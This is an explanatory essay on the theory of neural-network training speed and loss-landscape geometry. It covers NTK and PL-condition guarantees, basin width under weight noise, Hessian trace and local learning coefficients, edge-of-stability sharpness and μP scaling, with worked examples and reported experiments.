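Lee and colleagues, building on earlier work by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, showed that a sufficiently wide network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, as long as the learning rate stays below a threshold. For the squared loss and very small steps, the predictions after t steps are

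f(t) = y + e^(−ηKt)(f(0) − y),

where y is the list of targets. The part of the residual along each eigenvector of K decays at its own rate, and λmin sets the slowest. In a test on 128 handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in K shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

Under their scaling, K approaches a fixed matrix as the width grows. The theory with the cleanest guarantee of fast training therefore predicts that extra width eventually stops speeding up training.

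Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for networks of finite width. The smallest eigenvalue of K at the random starting point, λ₀, must be positive. The second derivatives of the network's outputs shrink as one over the square root of the width, so K changes little within a ball around the starting point. The PL condition therefore holds throughout the ball, with a constant μ somewhat below λ₀. If the ball is large enough, it contains a solution, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast without leaving the ball.

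The required width is very large, growing in proportion to n and to 1/μ raised to the power 6d + 2, where d is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers the power is 20, so halving μ raises the required width around a millionfold. Networks far narrower than this train well, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary in practice. The theorem also does not imply that doubling the width doubles the speed, because width only determines whether the guarantee applies.

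More recent work requires less width but relies on other assumptions. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, prove exponential convergence within a limited region around the starting point, with a width requirement that does not grow with the number of examples. They assume that K is positive at the start and changes smoothly, that the region is small enough for λmin to stay above zero, and that gradient descent stays in the region. The theorem covers only the squared loss and training on the full dataset at every step.

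Aich and colleagues tested these conditions on networks that distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 images and 250 steps. They computed λmin on 100 of the images:

| Width | Learning rate | λmin at start | λmin at end | Distance moved | Lowest PL ratio | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.15 | 5.1 | 0.066 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.17 | 6.9 | 0.049 |
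| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.025 | 1.87 | 4.6 | 0.065 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.148 | 0.109 | 0.16 | 14.4 | 0.053 |

The PL ratio is the squared gradient length divided by twice the gap between the current loss and the final loss. It measures how fast the loss is falling, while λmin gives only a lower limit on that speed.

The starting λmin nearly doubles with each doubling of width, as expected from a sum over parameters. At width 1,024 the old learning rate is too high, and the network moves about ten times as far and loses most of its λmin. Halving the learning rate fixes this and gives a PL ratio of 14.4, about twice the ratio at width 512. But progress per step depends on the learning rate times the ratio, which is about 0.007 at both widths, and the wider network ends with a slightly higher loss. This looks much like the example with identical weights, in which a larger kernel and a smaller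 learning rate cancel out.

Training is also much faster than the guarantee. At width 512, the distance from the final loss shrank by about 1.5 per cent per step, or a hundredfold in about 300 steps. A λmin of 0.06 guarantees a hundredfold reduction only after more than 70,000 steps. The true guarantee is weaker still, because λmin for all 11,982 images, averaged in the same way, can be at most about 1/120 of its value for the subset. The residuals evidently lie mostly along eigenvectors of K with much larger eigenvalues. Part of the gap also comes from measuring progress towards a final loss of 0.049 instead of zero. A theory of typical training speed would have to describe which directions the residuals lie along, so it would need more than λmin.

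### When extra neurons slow descent

Extra parameters can also make gradient descent much slower. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study a network trained to imitate a single neuron, whose fixed function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds up the outputs of one or more neurons of the same kind. Its inputs are random, and the loss is the average squared error over all possible inputs.

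With one neuron in the imitating network, the loss falls exponentially. With two or more, Xu and Du prove that it falls as 1/t³, where t is the training time, given small random starting weights and enough input dimensions. Each thousandfold cut in the loss then multiplies the total training time by ten, whereas with one neuron each such cut adds the same amount of time.

In the proof, the neurons first turn towards the target neuron's direction, and then their sum grows to match its length at an exponential rate. In the last, slow phase, the neurons add up to almost the right weights, but each one still points slightly to one side. The errors are concentrated on the thin wedge of inputs for which some neurons are on and others are off. The share of inputs in the wedge is proportional to the angle between the neurons, and the squared error within it is proportional to the square of the angle,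 so the loss is proportional to the cube of the angle.

A cubic valley is flatter at the bottom than any quadratic bowl. Its loss stays below one millionth out to an angle of about 0.01, compared with 0.001 for a bowl of similar scale. Its gradient shrinks as the loss to the power 2/3, but the PL condition requires the gradient to shrink no faster than the square root of the loss. The extra neurons have widened the basin, and its flatness slows gradient descent.

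This slow-down does not contradict the theorems for wide networks, which concern a finite set of examples. Here the loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite network has more parameters than examples. Xu and Du also note similar slow-downs in other problems, including fitting mixtures of normal distributions and factorising matrices. But the result concerns the final approach to a perfect solution, so training that stops earlier might not slow down in this way.

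### Depth in linear networks

Adding layers also adds parameters, and linear networks let us isolate its effect on speed. A linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, so extra layers do not let it express anything that a single large enough matrix could not. Xu and colleagues compare one matrix with a product of two. For the product, the PL condition cannot hold everywhere with a positive constant, because when both matrices are zero, the gradient is zero but the loss is not.

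A two-layer model with loss ½(x₁x₂ − 1)² can train faster or slower than a single weight with loss ½(w − 1)², depending on where it starts. With a learning rate of 0.01, if x₁ and x₂ both start at 0.01, their product takes about 690 steps to reach 0.99, while a single weight that starts at the same output takes about 460. The two-layer model is slower because its gradient is tiny near the origin. If both weights start at 0.5, the two-layer model takes about 285 steps and the single weight about 430. It is faster here because its curvature at the solution is 2, compared with 1 for the single weight, but the single weight could catch up with a higher learning rate.

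Xu and colleagues derive a bound on how fast the two-layer network trains near a solution. It contains the condition number of the single-matrix problem, multiplied by a penalty that depends on how unevenly the two weight matrices stretch their inputs. For suitably scaled random starting weights, the penalty approaches 1 as the width grows. In their experiments, the weight matrices had 10 rows and between 500 and 4,000 columns. Based on the random-matrix formula used above, the penalty at the start was probably about 1.8 with 500 columns and 1.2 with 4,000. In this bound, width speeds up training only by reducing the penalty that the second layer introduced, so even an extremely wide network trains no faster than a single matrix.

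### More tokens than parameters

Most of these guarantees require at least as many parameters as examples. K is a sum of m matrices, each with a single non-zero eigenvalue, so if m is smaller than n, λmin is zero everywhere. The inequality then guarantees only that the squared gradient is at least zero. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that the form of the PL condition used in these theorems is "not a useful concept in under-parameterized settings". Even the smallest network that Aich and colleagues tested had more than 12 parameters per image.

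Language-model pretraining has fewer parameters than equations to fit. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives a 10-billion-parameter model 200 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues count one equation for each output on each example, and a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the equations outnumber the parameters by more than 20 to 1. Language models are also trained with cross-entropy instead of the squared loss, so the step in the derivation that equates the squared length of the residuals with 2L fails. Aich and colleagues leave the extension to cross-entropy for future work.

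Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may behave as if they were over-parameterised until training stops. They require the PL condition only where the loss is above some threshold, and prove that gradient descent then reaches the threshold exponentially fast. But they assume this relaxed condition rather than derive it for networks with too few parameters to fit their data. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) still assumes a PL condition, in a version that adds up the gradients layer by layer, and cites over-parameterisation to justify it. That version measures the loss from its lowest attainable value instead of from zero, so it can also hold for a model that cannot fit all its data.

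The random-features model also applies when there are fewer features than examples, if we measure each model's progress towards its own capacity floor. The formula for the condition number is symmetric in m and n, so the condition number is 2.8 with one feature for every 16 examples, 9 with one for every four, and 34 with one for every two. Adding features in this range makes the condition number worse, and a larger model takes more steps to settle at its floor.

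The larger model still reaches any given loss sooner. If the targets are random, the lowest loss a model can reach is 1 − m/n of its starting loss, which is 94, 75 and 50 per cent for these three models. One step at the best fixed learning rate reduces the loss to n/(n + m) of its starting value on average, which is 94, 80 and 67 per cent. Each larger model's first step therefore takes it below the lowest loss the next smaller one can reach, even though its bowl is more elongated. Real text is far more predictable than random targets, but the example shows that a larger model can need fewer steps to reach a given loss even when its landscape is harder to descend.

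## Does the low-loss region around a trained model get wider as models grow?

Larger trained networks usually tolerate more random noise in their weights, which supports claim (a). How much wider their basins are, and sometimes whether they are wider at all, depends on the unit we use to measure the noise. Many comparisons also change other things besides the number of parameters. Theory does not settle the question, because the examples of identical weights and random features lead to different conclusions.

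### Measuring width with random noise

The usual test adds random noise to every weight of a trained model and records how much the loss rises. As in the two-parameter bowl, independent noise with standard deviation σ raises it on average by about

½σ² tr(H),

where tr(H) is the Hessian trace. The slope of the surface contributes nothing on average, because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. The terms that pair two different weights also cancel, which leaves each weight's own curvature.

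An experimenter can instead fix the total length of the noise, ρ. Noise of size σ on each of d weights has a length of about σ√d, so σ² equals ρ²/d and the expected rise is

½ρ² tr(H)/d.

The result depends on the total curvature (the trace) if σ is fixed and on the average curvature per parameter if ρ is fixed, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model with 10¹⁰ parameters and a trace of 10⁴ has ten times the total curvature of a model with 10⁸ parameters and a trace of 10³, but a tenth of the average curvature.

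| Noise | Rise in loss, small model | Rise in loss, large model | Which looks wider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.001 on every weight | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Small |
| Total length ρ = 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | Large |
| 5 per cent of a typical weight | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | Neither |

The last row assumes a relationship between weight size and model width. Under the standard parameterisation, random starting weights shrink roughly as one over the square root of the width, and the number of parameters grows as the square of the width. If the large model differs only in being ten times as wide, and training preserves these proportions, its typical weight is √10 times smaller, so a typical weight of 0.02 in the small model corresponds to about 0.0063 in the large one. Noise in proportion to the weights then raises the loss of both models by the same amount.

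A claim that large models have wider basins needs to specify how width is measured. Distance in weight space is a sensible measure for asking how far training can move a model before it loses an ability. The size of the noise relative to the weights is better for comparing models whose weights differ in scale.

The figures in the example are realistic. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 127 million parameters on web text as the baseline for their noise-trained optimiser, then measured its loss as they added increasing noise to every weight. The loss without noise was 3.05.

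| σ | Measured rise in loss | Rise predicted by ½σ² tr(H) with a trace of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.035 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

A trace of 1,600 fits the first two rows, though rounding in the losses allows anything from about 1,400 to 1,800. Beyond σ = 0.01 the loss climbs much faster than the formula predicts. The trace therefore describes only the floor of the basin, and two models with the same trace could have walls at different distances.

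### Rescaling a network without changing it

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection to measuring flatness. In networks of rectified neurons, the kind that Xu and Du studied, we can multiply the weights entering a layer and divide those leaving it by the same positive number, as with the two tables of weights at the start. This changes the curvature but not the outputs.

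The loss ½(x₁x₂ − 1)² from the previous section has the same property. At a solution, its Hessian trace is x₁² + x₂², which is 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and 100.01 at x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0.1. Both solutions compute the same function, but noise of σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 at the first and by 0.5 at the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, rescaling can make the sharpness and the trace at a minimum as large as we like without changing the predictions.

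They wanted to challenge the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data, and their examples are artificial. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, reply that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such lopsided networks, because layers that start out balanced tend to stay balanced. This is a fair answer for two networks of the same size trained with the same recipe, but it doesn't cover networks of different sizes, whose weights differ in scale by design.

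*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a solution's apparent width can depend on the size of its weights. The paper compares nine-layer image classifiers trained with batches of 128 and 8,192 images. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wider. With weight decay, it looked sharper, although small batches gave the lower test error both times. Small batches mean more steps per pass through the data, so weight decay shrank the weights more. A disturbance of the same size affects the loss more when the weights are smaller, which made the small-batch solution look sharper.

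Their remedy was filter normalisation. A filter is the set of weights that feeds one neuron or, in an image network, one feature detector. They drew a random direction and rescaled each filter in it to the length of the corresponding filter in the trained network. If a layer's weights are ten times as large, the noise is ten times as large. In the two-weight example, noise of 10 per cent on each weight raises the loss by 0.01 at both solutions. With filter normalisation, the two image classifiers differed much less in flatness, and the flatter one had the lower test error.

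The remedy is incomplete because rescaling single neurons can still change the usual measures, according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021). A neuron's incoming weights make up one filter, but each of its outgoing weights belongs to a different filter in the next layer. If we double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones, the noise on the incoming weights doubles as it should. The noise on the outgoing weights barely changes instead of halving, because the length of each of those filters depends mostly on its other weights.

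### Measuring volume

A basin can also be measured by its volume instead of its width in one direction. Dinh and colleagues defined this as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. They proved that, for rectified networks with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum that doesn't have an all-zero layer. For example, the low-loss region of the two-weight loss is a strip between two hyperbolas that continues forever as x₁ grows. Its thickness shrinks only in proportion to 1/x₁, so its area is infinite.

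Comparing finite volumes would not help much either, because volumes in 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ dimensions have different units, like an area and a length.

The local learning coefficient avoids both difficulties. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. As the tolerance ε approaches zero, the volume of the low-loss region near a given solution shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. In a bowl, the width along each curved direction is proportional to √ε, so each such direction adds ½ to λ. A perfectly flat direction adds nothing. The two-parameter bowl has λ = 1, so reducing the tolerance a hundredfold reduces the area a hundredfold. The loss ½(x₁x₂ − 1)² has λ = ½ at its solutions, so the same reduction in tolerance reduces the area only tenfold. Rescaling the weights multiplies the volume by a constant and doesn't change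 λ.

A small λ means that the region stays large under a strict tolerance, but this gives no simple rule about model size. For the identical weights of the previous section, λ is ½ however many weights there are. For random features, λ is half the number of features until they match the number of examples, and then it stops rising. λ would therefore rise as a model with fewer parameters than examples grows, because more directions affect the loss. A better way to compare sizes is by how far λ falls below d/2, its value when every direction is curved. Even then, we could not derive a stable learning rate or a noise tolerance from λ, because it describes how the region shrinks and not how far away its edges are.

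### Early findings on network width

The idea that bigger networks have smoother loss landscapes was popular before language models were large, and much of the evidence came from pictures of the loss surface. Li and colleagues plotted the loss along filter-normalised directions to compare image classifiers of different designs. They trained standard networks with 20, 56 and 110 layers, the same networks without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer), and versions with more filters in each layer. According to *FuNNscope* (2022), the wider networks and those with skip connections had flatter minima and larger regions that looked convex.

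Depth had the opposite effect in networks without skip connections. Li and colleagues found that the loss surface went quickly from nearly convex to chaotic as they added layers, and the deeper networks needed a starting learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Adding parameters can therefore make a landscape harder to descend, and the claim that larger models have wider basins holds, at best, only for some ways of growing a network.

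Fort and Jastrzebski also list network width among the settings that widen the low-loss region, which they describe as a tunnel around the path of training, but their plotted results cover the learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and a penalty on large weights. Raising any of these widened the tunnel, though for dropout and the penalty the effect disappeared at high values. The learning rate result complicates claim (b), because if larger steps lead training into wider regions, a wide basin may result from large steps rather than make them possible.

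Pictures of this kind also leave out nearly all of the space. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (Geniesse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended them to three and four directions and found many more minima and saddle points in four than in three. A flat landscape can also belong to a model that has learned very little. In the same study, networks that learned to solve an equation from physics sat in funnels, where a small disturbance raised the loss quickly. Networks that failed to solve it had flatter, bowl-like surroundings, because their loss was already high and a disturbance changed it little.

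Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, tested the effect of network width directly, using image classifiers up to 32 times their normal width. They measured the distance between two separately trained copies of a network, then moved one copy that far in a random direction. This made narrow networks worse but hardly changed the accuracy or loss of wide ones.

They attribute this mostly to how the noise scales with width. A layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, so noise of total length ρ changes each weight by only about ρ/n. If the layer's input has length |z|, the noise changes its output by about ρ|z|/√n. The output of a layer 16 times as wide therefore changes a quarter as much for an input of the same length. This is the fixed-length case in the second row of the table of noise units, where adding parameters leaves less noise on each one. The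 distance between separately trained copies did not grow much with width in these experiments, because weight decay kept the weights small.

Another way to look for a shared basin is to average the weights of two trained networks. If the average performs as well as the originals, the loss does not rise along the straight line between them. Ito and colleagues found that averaging works better the wider the networks are. At 16 times the normal width, averaging lowered a simple digit classifier's accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points. At 32 times the normal width, it lowered a standard image network's accuracy by about 2.7 points.

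Although averaging wide networks preserved their accuracy, the averaged network's loss stayed well above that of the originals until the researchers rescaled its outputs, so the result doesn't show that wide networks all end up in one large basin. The researchers explain that two wide networks use nearly perpendicular sets of weights, so their average contains both networks side by side, each at half strength in every layer. With four weight matrices, the combined output is a sixteenth of the sum of the two original outputs, which keeps the ranking of the answers but makes the network far less confident. Averaging also required weight matrices that depend on only a few directions, and it failed when weaker weight decay removed that structure.

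### Language models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of language models by size, using six of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each model they drew one random direction δ, with an independent normal value for every weight, and tested the model at θ + αδ, where θ are the trained weights. So α is the noise per weight, σ. They used only the chat versions, since the pretrained versions cannot hold a conversation and so do badly on these tests.

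They scored each model on four benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). They then rescaled each curve so the best score became zero and the worst became one.

Testing a single random direction is more informative than it sounds, because in a space with very many dimensions nearly all random directions have about the same curvature. In the million-parameter bowl described earlier, which has one curvature of 20 and the rest of 0.001, the rise in loss varies by only about 3 per cent from one random direction to the next. Chen and colleagues also concluded from 100,000 samples, with 99 per cent confidence, that over 90 per cent of random directions left the safety score of the 7-billion-parameter model unchanged.

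Their scores for this model, Qwen2.5-7B, show what they mean by a basin. General knowledge stayed at 0.76 and mathematics at 0.84 with noise of up to 0.0015 per weight, and the safety score stayed at a perfect 1 up to 0.001. Programming was a little less stable:

| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

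The 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no clear basin. Its scores worsened smoothly as the noise grew, as they do in small networks. Basins appeared and widened with model size on all four benchmarks. The 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

Measuring width by noise per weight or by total length gives the same ranking here. Chen and colleagues take the basin of the 7-billion model to extend to σ = 0.003, which they convert to a length of about 251. The chat version lies only 26 from the pretrained version. A basin twice as wide per weight around a model with 32 billion parameters would have a length of roughly 1,070, more than four times as long. The same noise per weight moves a larger model farther in total, so it is the stricter test for a large model, and the largest model passed it.

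But σ is a poor unit for comparing models from different families. Noise of 0.005 raised the 127-million-parameter model's loss by only 0.02, but it halved the programming score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model about 55 times as large. This does not show that small models have wider basins, because the two tests differ in nearly every respect. The scale of the weights may well differ between the models too, in which case the same σ would disturb one much more than the other.

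### Random directions and the worst direction

To find the most harmful direction, Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to raise the loss as much as possible, keeping the direction as long as a typical random one. All four scores had fallen to the bottom by the smallest distance they plotted, both in Qwen2.5-7B and in two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model. The curves overlap completely, so they don't show which model has the wider basin in its worst direction.

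As in the million-parameter bowl, the rise in loss from a random move depends on the average curvature (the trace divided by the number of parameters), and the rise from a move in the worst direction depends on the sharpness. Suppose a model grows a hundredfold while its trace and sharpness stay the same. For moves of a fixed length, the rise in loss from a random move becomes a hundred times smaller, but the rise from the worst move doesn't change. A large model can therefore be less sensitive than a small one to random moves while remaining just as sensitive in its worst direction.

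Training moves a model in a direction somewhere between these two kinds. To see where, Chen and colleagues took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and a fine-tuned version of it, stretched it to the length of a random direction, and moved the model along it. For the developer's own long-context version, the basin looked much as it does in random directions, but it was narrower and sharper for a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. For a version trained for ten steps on harmful requests, the safety score collapsed rapidly while the other scores held up.

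If the width depends this much on direction, random noise may be a poor way to judge how easily gradient descent moves, because the gradient points mostly along the steeper directions.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

The flat floor appears only with right-or-wrong scoring, because such a score does not change until the noise is big enough to flip an answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and scores the right one higher by some margin. Noise that shifts this margin by less than the margin's size changes the probabilities but not the choice, so it takes twice the shift to change the choice of a model with twice the margin. A larger model could therefore have a wider basin on a benchmark because its margins are larger, even if its outputs respond to noise just as a small model's do. Chen and colleagues found wider basins for easy benchmarks than for hard ones, which fits this explanation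 because any given benchmark is easier for a larger model.

They argue that a threshold effect, where the noise is too small to change the most likely token, does not fully explain why the behavior is stable. With noise of σ = 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B refused a request for help with hacking a government database every time, but in different words. The model always picked the most likely token, so the noise alone changed which tokens it chose.

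This is only one prompt, and the noise level is puzzling because the programming score had already fallen to zero at 0.006 in the paper's other measurements. The paper also gives this model's basin size variously as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. These experiments probably did not all measure noise on the same scale, so the table of scores is the safer guide.

Rescaling the curves may also exaggerate the effect of size. A model that guesses on MMLU, a four-choice test, scores about 0.25. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.76, which is 0.51 above chance, so a drop of 0.02 is about 4 per cent of its range. For a weak model with a score of 0.35, the same drop would be 20 per cent of the range. Its curve would seem to leave the floor much earlier, and random fluctuations in the score would look like slopes.

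### What else differs between small and large models

In the Qwen2.5 comparison, the final loss, the amount of training and the scale of the weights may vary along with model size.

The final loss affects curvature directly. When a model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to its output score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A model that predicts better therefore has a flatter loss, other things being equal, even with the same number of parameters. The relation can reverse when the loss is very high, as it did in the failed physics networks. The formula also allows this, because the curvature is largest at p = 0.5 and falls again when the model is confidently wrong.

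Basins change during training. Chen and colleagues found that the basin of their 127-million-parameter model widened steadily during pretraining. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss has nearly stopped improving could make models more robust. If a developer trains a large model for longer than a small one, some of the large model's extra width may come from the longer training rather than its size.

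On real text, an experiment comparing model sizes can't hold both the loss and the number of tokens fixed, because a larger model reaches a lower loss from the same tokens. Comparing models at equal loss is more useful for testing the hypothesis about speed, because we defined learning faster at equal loss. It is also a harder test for the larger model, which would have trained on fewer tokens and so had less time to widen its basin.

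Differences in weight scale could bias the result, because the same σ disturbs smaller weights proportionally more. If the 32-billion model has smaller weights than the 7-billion model, as its greater width would suggest, the comparison understates its advantage, and if it has larger weights, the comparison overstates it. Measuring noise as a fraction of each model's typical weight would correct for this.

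*Beyond Autoregression* (2026) is about running language models on analogue chips, which store weights imprecisely, but it has several of the missing controls. It compares an ordinary language model with a diffusion model. The two have the same scale and matching training, and the simulated noise is proportional to the weights. The analysis also separates the gap between the undisturbed models from the further damage that noise causes. The same design would work for models of different sizes if they were matched on loss instead of scale.

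### Comparing models at nearly the same loss

Liu and colleagues came closest to such a comparison for model size. They generated sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences at random, with a vocabulary of 200 symbols. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They trained models to fill in missing symbols, and all the models with 9 million parameters or more reached a loss between 3.204 and 3.208. These differences were too small to explain much.

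To compare the traces fairly, they treated every small model as a large one. Copying each neuron and reducing the weights to compensate doubles a network's width without changing its outputs. This also leaves the Hessian trace unchanged for simple networks, and for most of the parameters in language models. In the two-weight example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 becomes four weights of 1/√2 in the wider model x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the output is still 1 and the trace is still 2.

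This solves the problem of units, because all the models are now in a space with the same number of dimensions, where fixed noise per weight and fixed total length give the same ranking. It also provides a theoretical argument for claim (a). A large network contains a copy of every smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as theirs. This doesn't show that training finds that solution, but Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with noisy batches tends to drift towards flatter solutions once the loss is at its minimum.

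| Parameters | 9M | 18M | 24M | 75M | 210M | 950M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 19.8 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 12.6 |

The trace fell with each increase in model size, but a model about a hundred times as large had a trace only 36 per cent lower. The tolerable noise is proportional to one over the square root of the trace, so the larger model could take about 25 per cent more noise for the same rise in loss. More than half of the reduction in the trace came between 9 and 24 million parameters.

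On a second dataset, which Liu and colleagues generated with a small language model, the trace fell much more, from 79.7 at 18 million parameters to 7.1 at 950 million. The smallest models' losses were probably further from the minimum on this dataset, so some of the fall may come from better predictions.

Other choices changed the trace by similar amounts. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 330 million parameters on a collection of novels, with and without dropout and weight decay. The loss on unseen text was the same, but the trace was 24.6 with them and 34.9 without. In a 235-million model trained on the grammar data, the trace fell from 22.8 to 7.8 over the course of training, and it was still falling after the loss had levelled off. If an experiment changed the regularisation or the length of training along with the model size, researchers could easily mistake these effects for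 effects of model size.

These results support claim (a) for random directions, but the effect is smaller than the Qwen2.5 curves suggest. The evidence at equal loss comes from artificial sentences of at most 32 symbols, which a model with 9 million parameters could already predict almost perfectly, whereas on real text even the largest models remain above the lowest possible loss and extra parameters keep improving predictions. The trace can also fall while the steepest curvature stays the same or rises.

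## Does the landscape become less sharp during training as models grow?

Liu and colleagues found that the Hessian trace falls as models grow, but the trace describes how a model responds to random noise. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, limits the size of a stable gradient descent step, so claim (b) needs the sharpness to fall with model size. In general, it does not. Under μP, the scaling rule that keeps the best learning rate nearly the same at every width, sharpness follows almost the same path in narrow and wide networks, and the wide ones still train faster.

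### The edge of stability

As the two-parameter bowl showed, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

The sharpness of a neural network's loss, unlike that of a quadratic bowl, changes during training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recounts 2021 experiments in which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at every step. The sharpness often rose until it was close to 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. It then hovered near 2/η for a long time without training diverging, and the loss rose on some steps but kept falling over longer stretches. Cohen's group called this regime the edge of stability.

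The two-weight loss ½(x₁x₂ − 1)² shows how gradient descent can bring the sharpness back below the limit. The sharpness at a solution is x₁² + x₂², and with a learning rate of 0.25 the limit is 8. If gradient descent starts at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.35, next to a solution with a sharpness of 9.1, the output x₁x₂ swings above and below its target of 1 by more each time. But each step also multiplies x₁² − x₂² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error in the output, so large swings make the two weights more equal, which reduces the sharpness. After about 15 steps the swings begin to shrink, and the weights settle at about 2.56 and 0.39, where the sharpness is 6.7.

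The sharpness at the end of training can therefore depend more on the learning rate than on the model. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests this on a very small transformer, using 56 learning rates η between 0.02 and 4 with the same architecture and the full dataset in every run. Across a hundredfold range of learning rates, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. The same network can end up with a sharpness of about 100 or about 1, depending on the learning rate.

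Sharpness at the edge of stability depends on the learning rate, so comparing it across model sizes can be misleading. Under Kaplan's rule of thumb, a model with a billion parameters gets a learning rate 3.7 times lower than a model with a million. If both trained at the edge of stability, the larger one would be 3.7 times as sharp because of its learning rate alone. With equal learning rates, both would be equally sharp. It is more informative to measure how quickly each model reaches the edge of stability and which learning rate gives it the lowest loss.

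### What μP changes

A linear network with one hidden layer shows why the scaling rule matters. Each of its N neurons has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and the output is the sum of the products ab, divided by a scale factor. All weights start with a typical size of 1, and we assume the products initially cancel, so the output is zero. The target is 3.

The neural tangent parameterisation divides the sum by √N and uses the same learning rate, η₀, at every width. It is the kind of scaling that Lee and colleagues used in their theory of very wide networks. μP divides the sum by N and multiplies the learning rate by N. To compare sharpness fairly, we multiply the Hessian by the same factor as the learning rate, so the stability limit is 2/η₀ in both cases. In these units, the sharpness at a solution is the average of a² plus the average of b². It is 2 at the start, and very small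 steps bring it to these values:

| Width | Final sharpness, neural tangent parameterisation | Final sharpness, μP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Under the neural tangent parameterisation, the average product ab only has to reach 3/√N. A wide network can do this with tiny changes to its weights, so its sharpness barely moves. Under μP, the average product must reach 3 at every width, so the weights have to grow, and the sharpness grows with them. In a deeper network, this change in the weights lets the hidden neurons learn to respond to new patterns in the data. This is called feature learning, and μP keeps it as the width grows, while the neural tangent parameterisation loses it.

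The flatter landscape in the middle column is no advantage here. As in the example with identical weights, the error shrinks along the only curved direction, so near the solution the μP networks reduce the remaining error about three times as fast if both use the same small η₀.

μP also shows how little a flatter landscape can mean. Without the correction for the learning rate, the sharpness of the μP network is 6.3/N, and the Hessian trace is the same. A network ten times as wide has a tenth of the curvature and tolerates about three times as much noise on each weight, so claim (a) is true. It also takes learning rates ten times as high, as claim (b) requires. But as in the bowl whose curvatures both fell tenfold, the gradient shrinks by the same proportion, and training is no faster.

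The rule is different for Adam, because the size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the gradient. A neuron in a wide layer adds up changes from many incoming weights, so its output would change too much if every weight moved as far as in a narrow layer. μP for Adam therefore divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so each weight moves less per step in a wider model.

Common practice follows neither rule exactly. Under the standard parameterisation, wider networks start with smaller random weights, but nothing rescales the output or the learning rate. In the linear network, the starting sharpness then grows in proportion to the width, so the highest stable learning rate falls. This may be why Kaplan and colleagues' larger models diverged at learning rates that were stable for small ones.

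### Sharpness at different widths

In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) compared these rules on real networks. Most were convolutional image classifiers, whose width is the number of filters in a layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The team repeated some runs on larger image collections and also trained vision transformers and small language models. They periodically measured the sharpness on one fixed batch by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until it lined up with the direction of greatest curvature. As in the linear network, they corrected the Hessian for the scaling of the learning rate.

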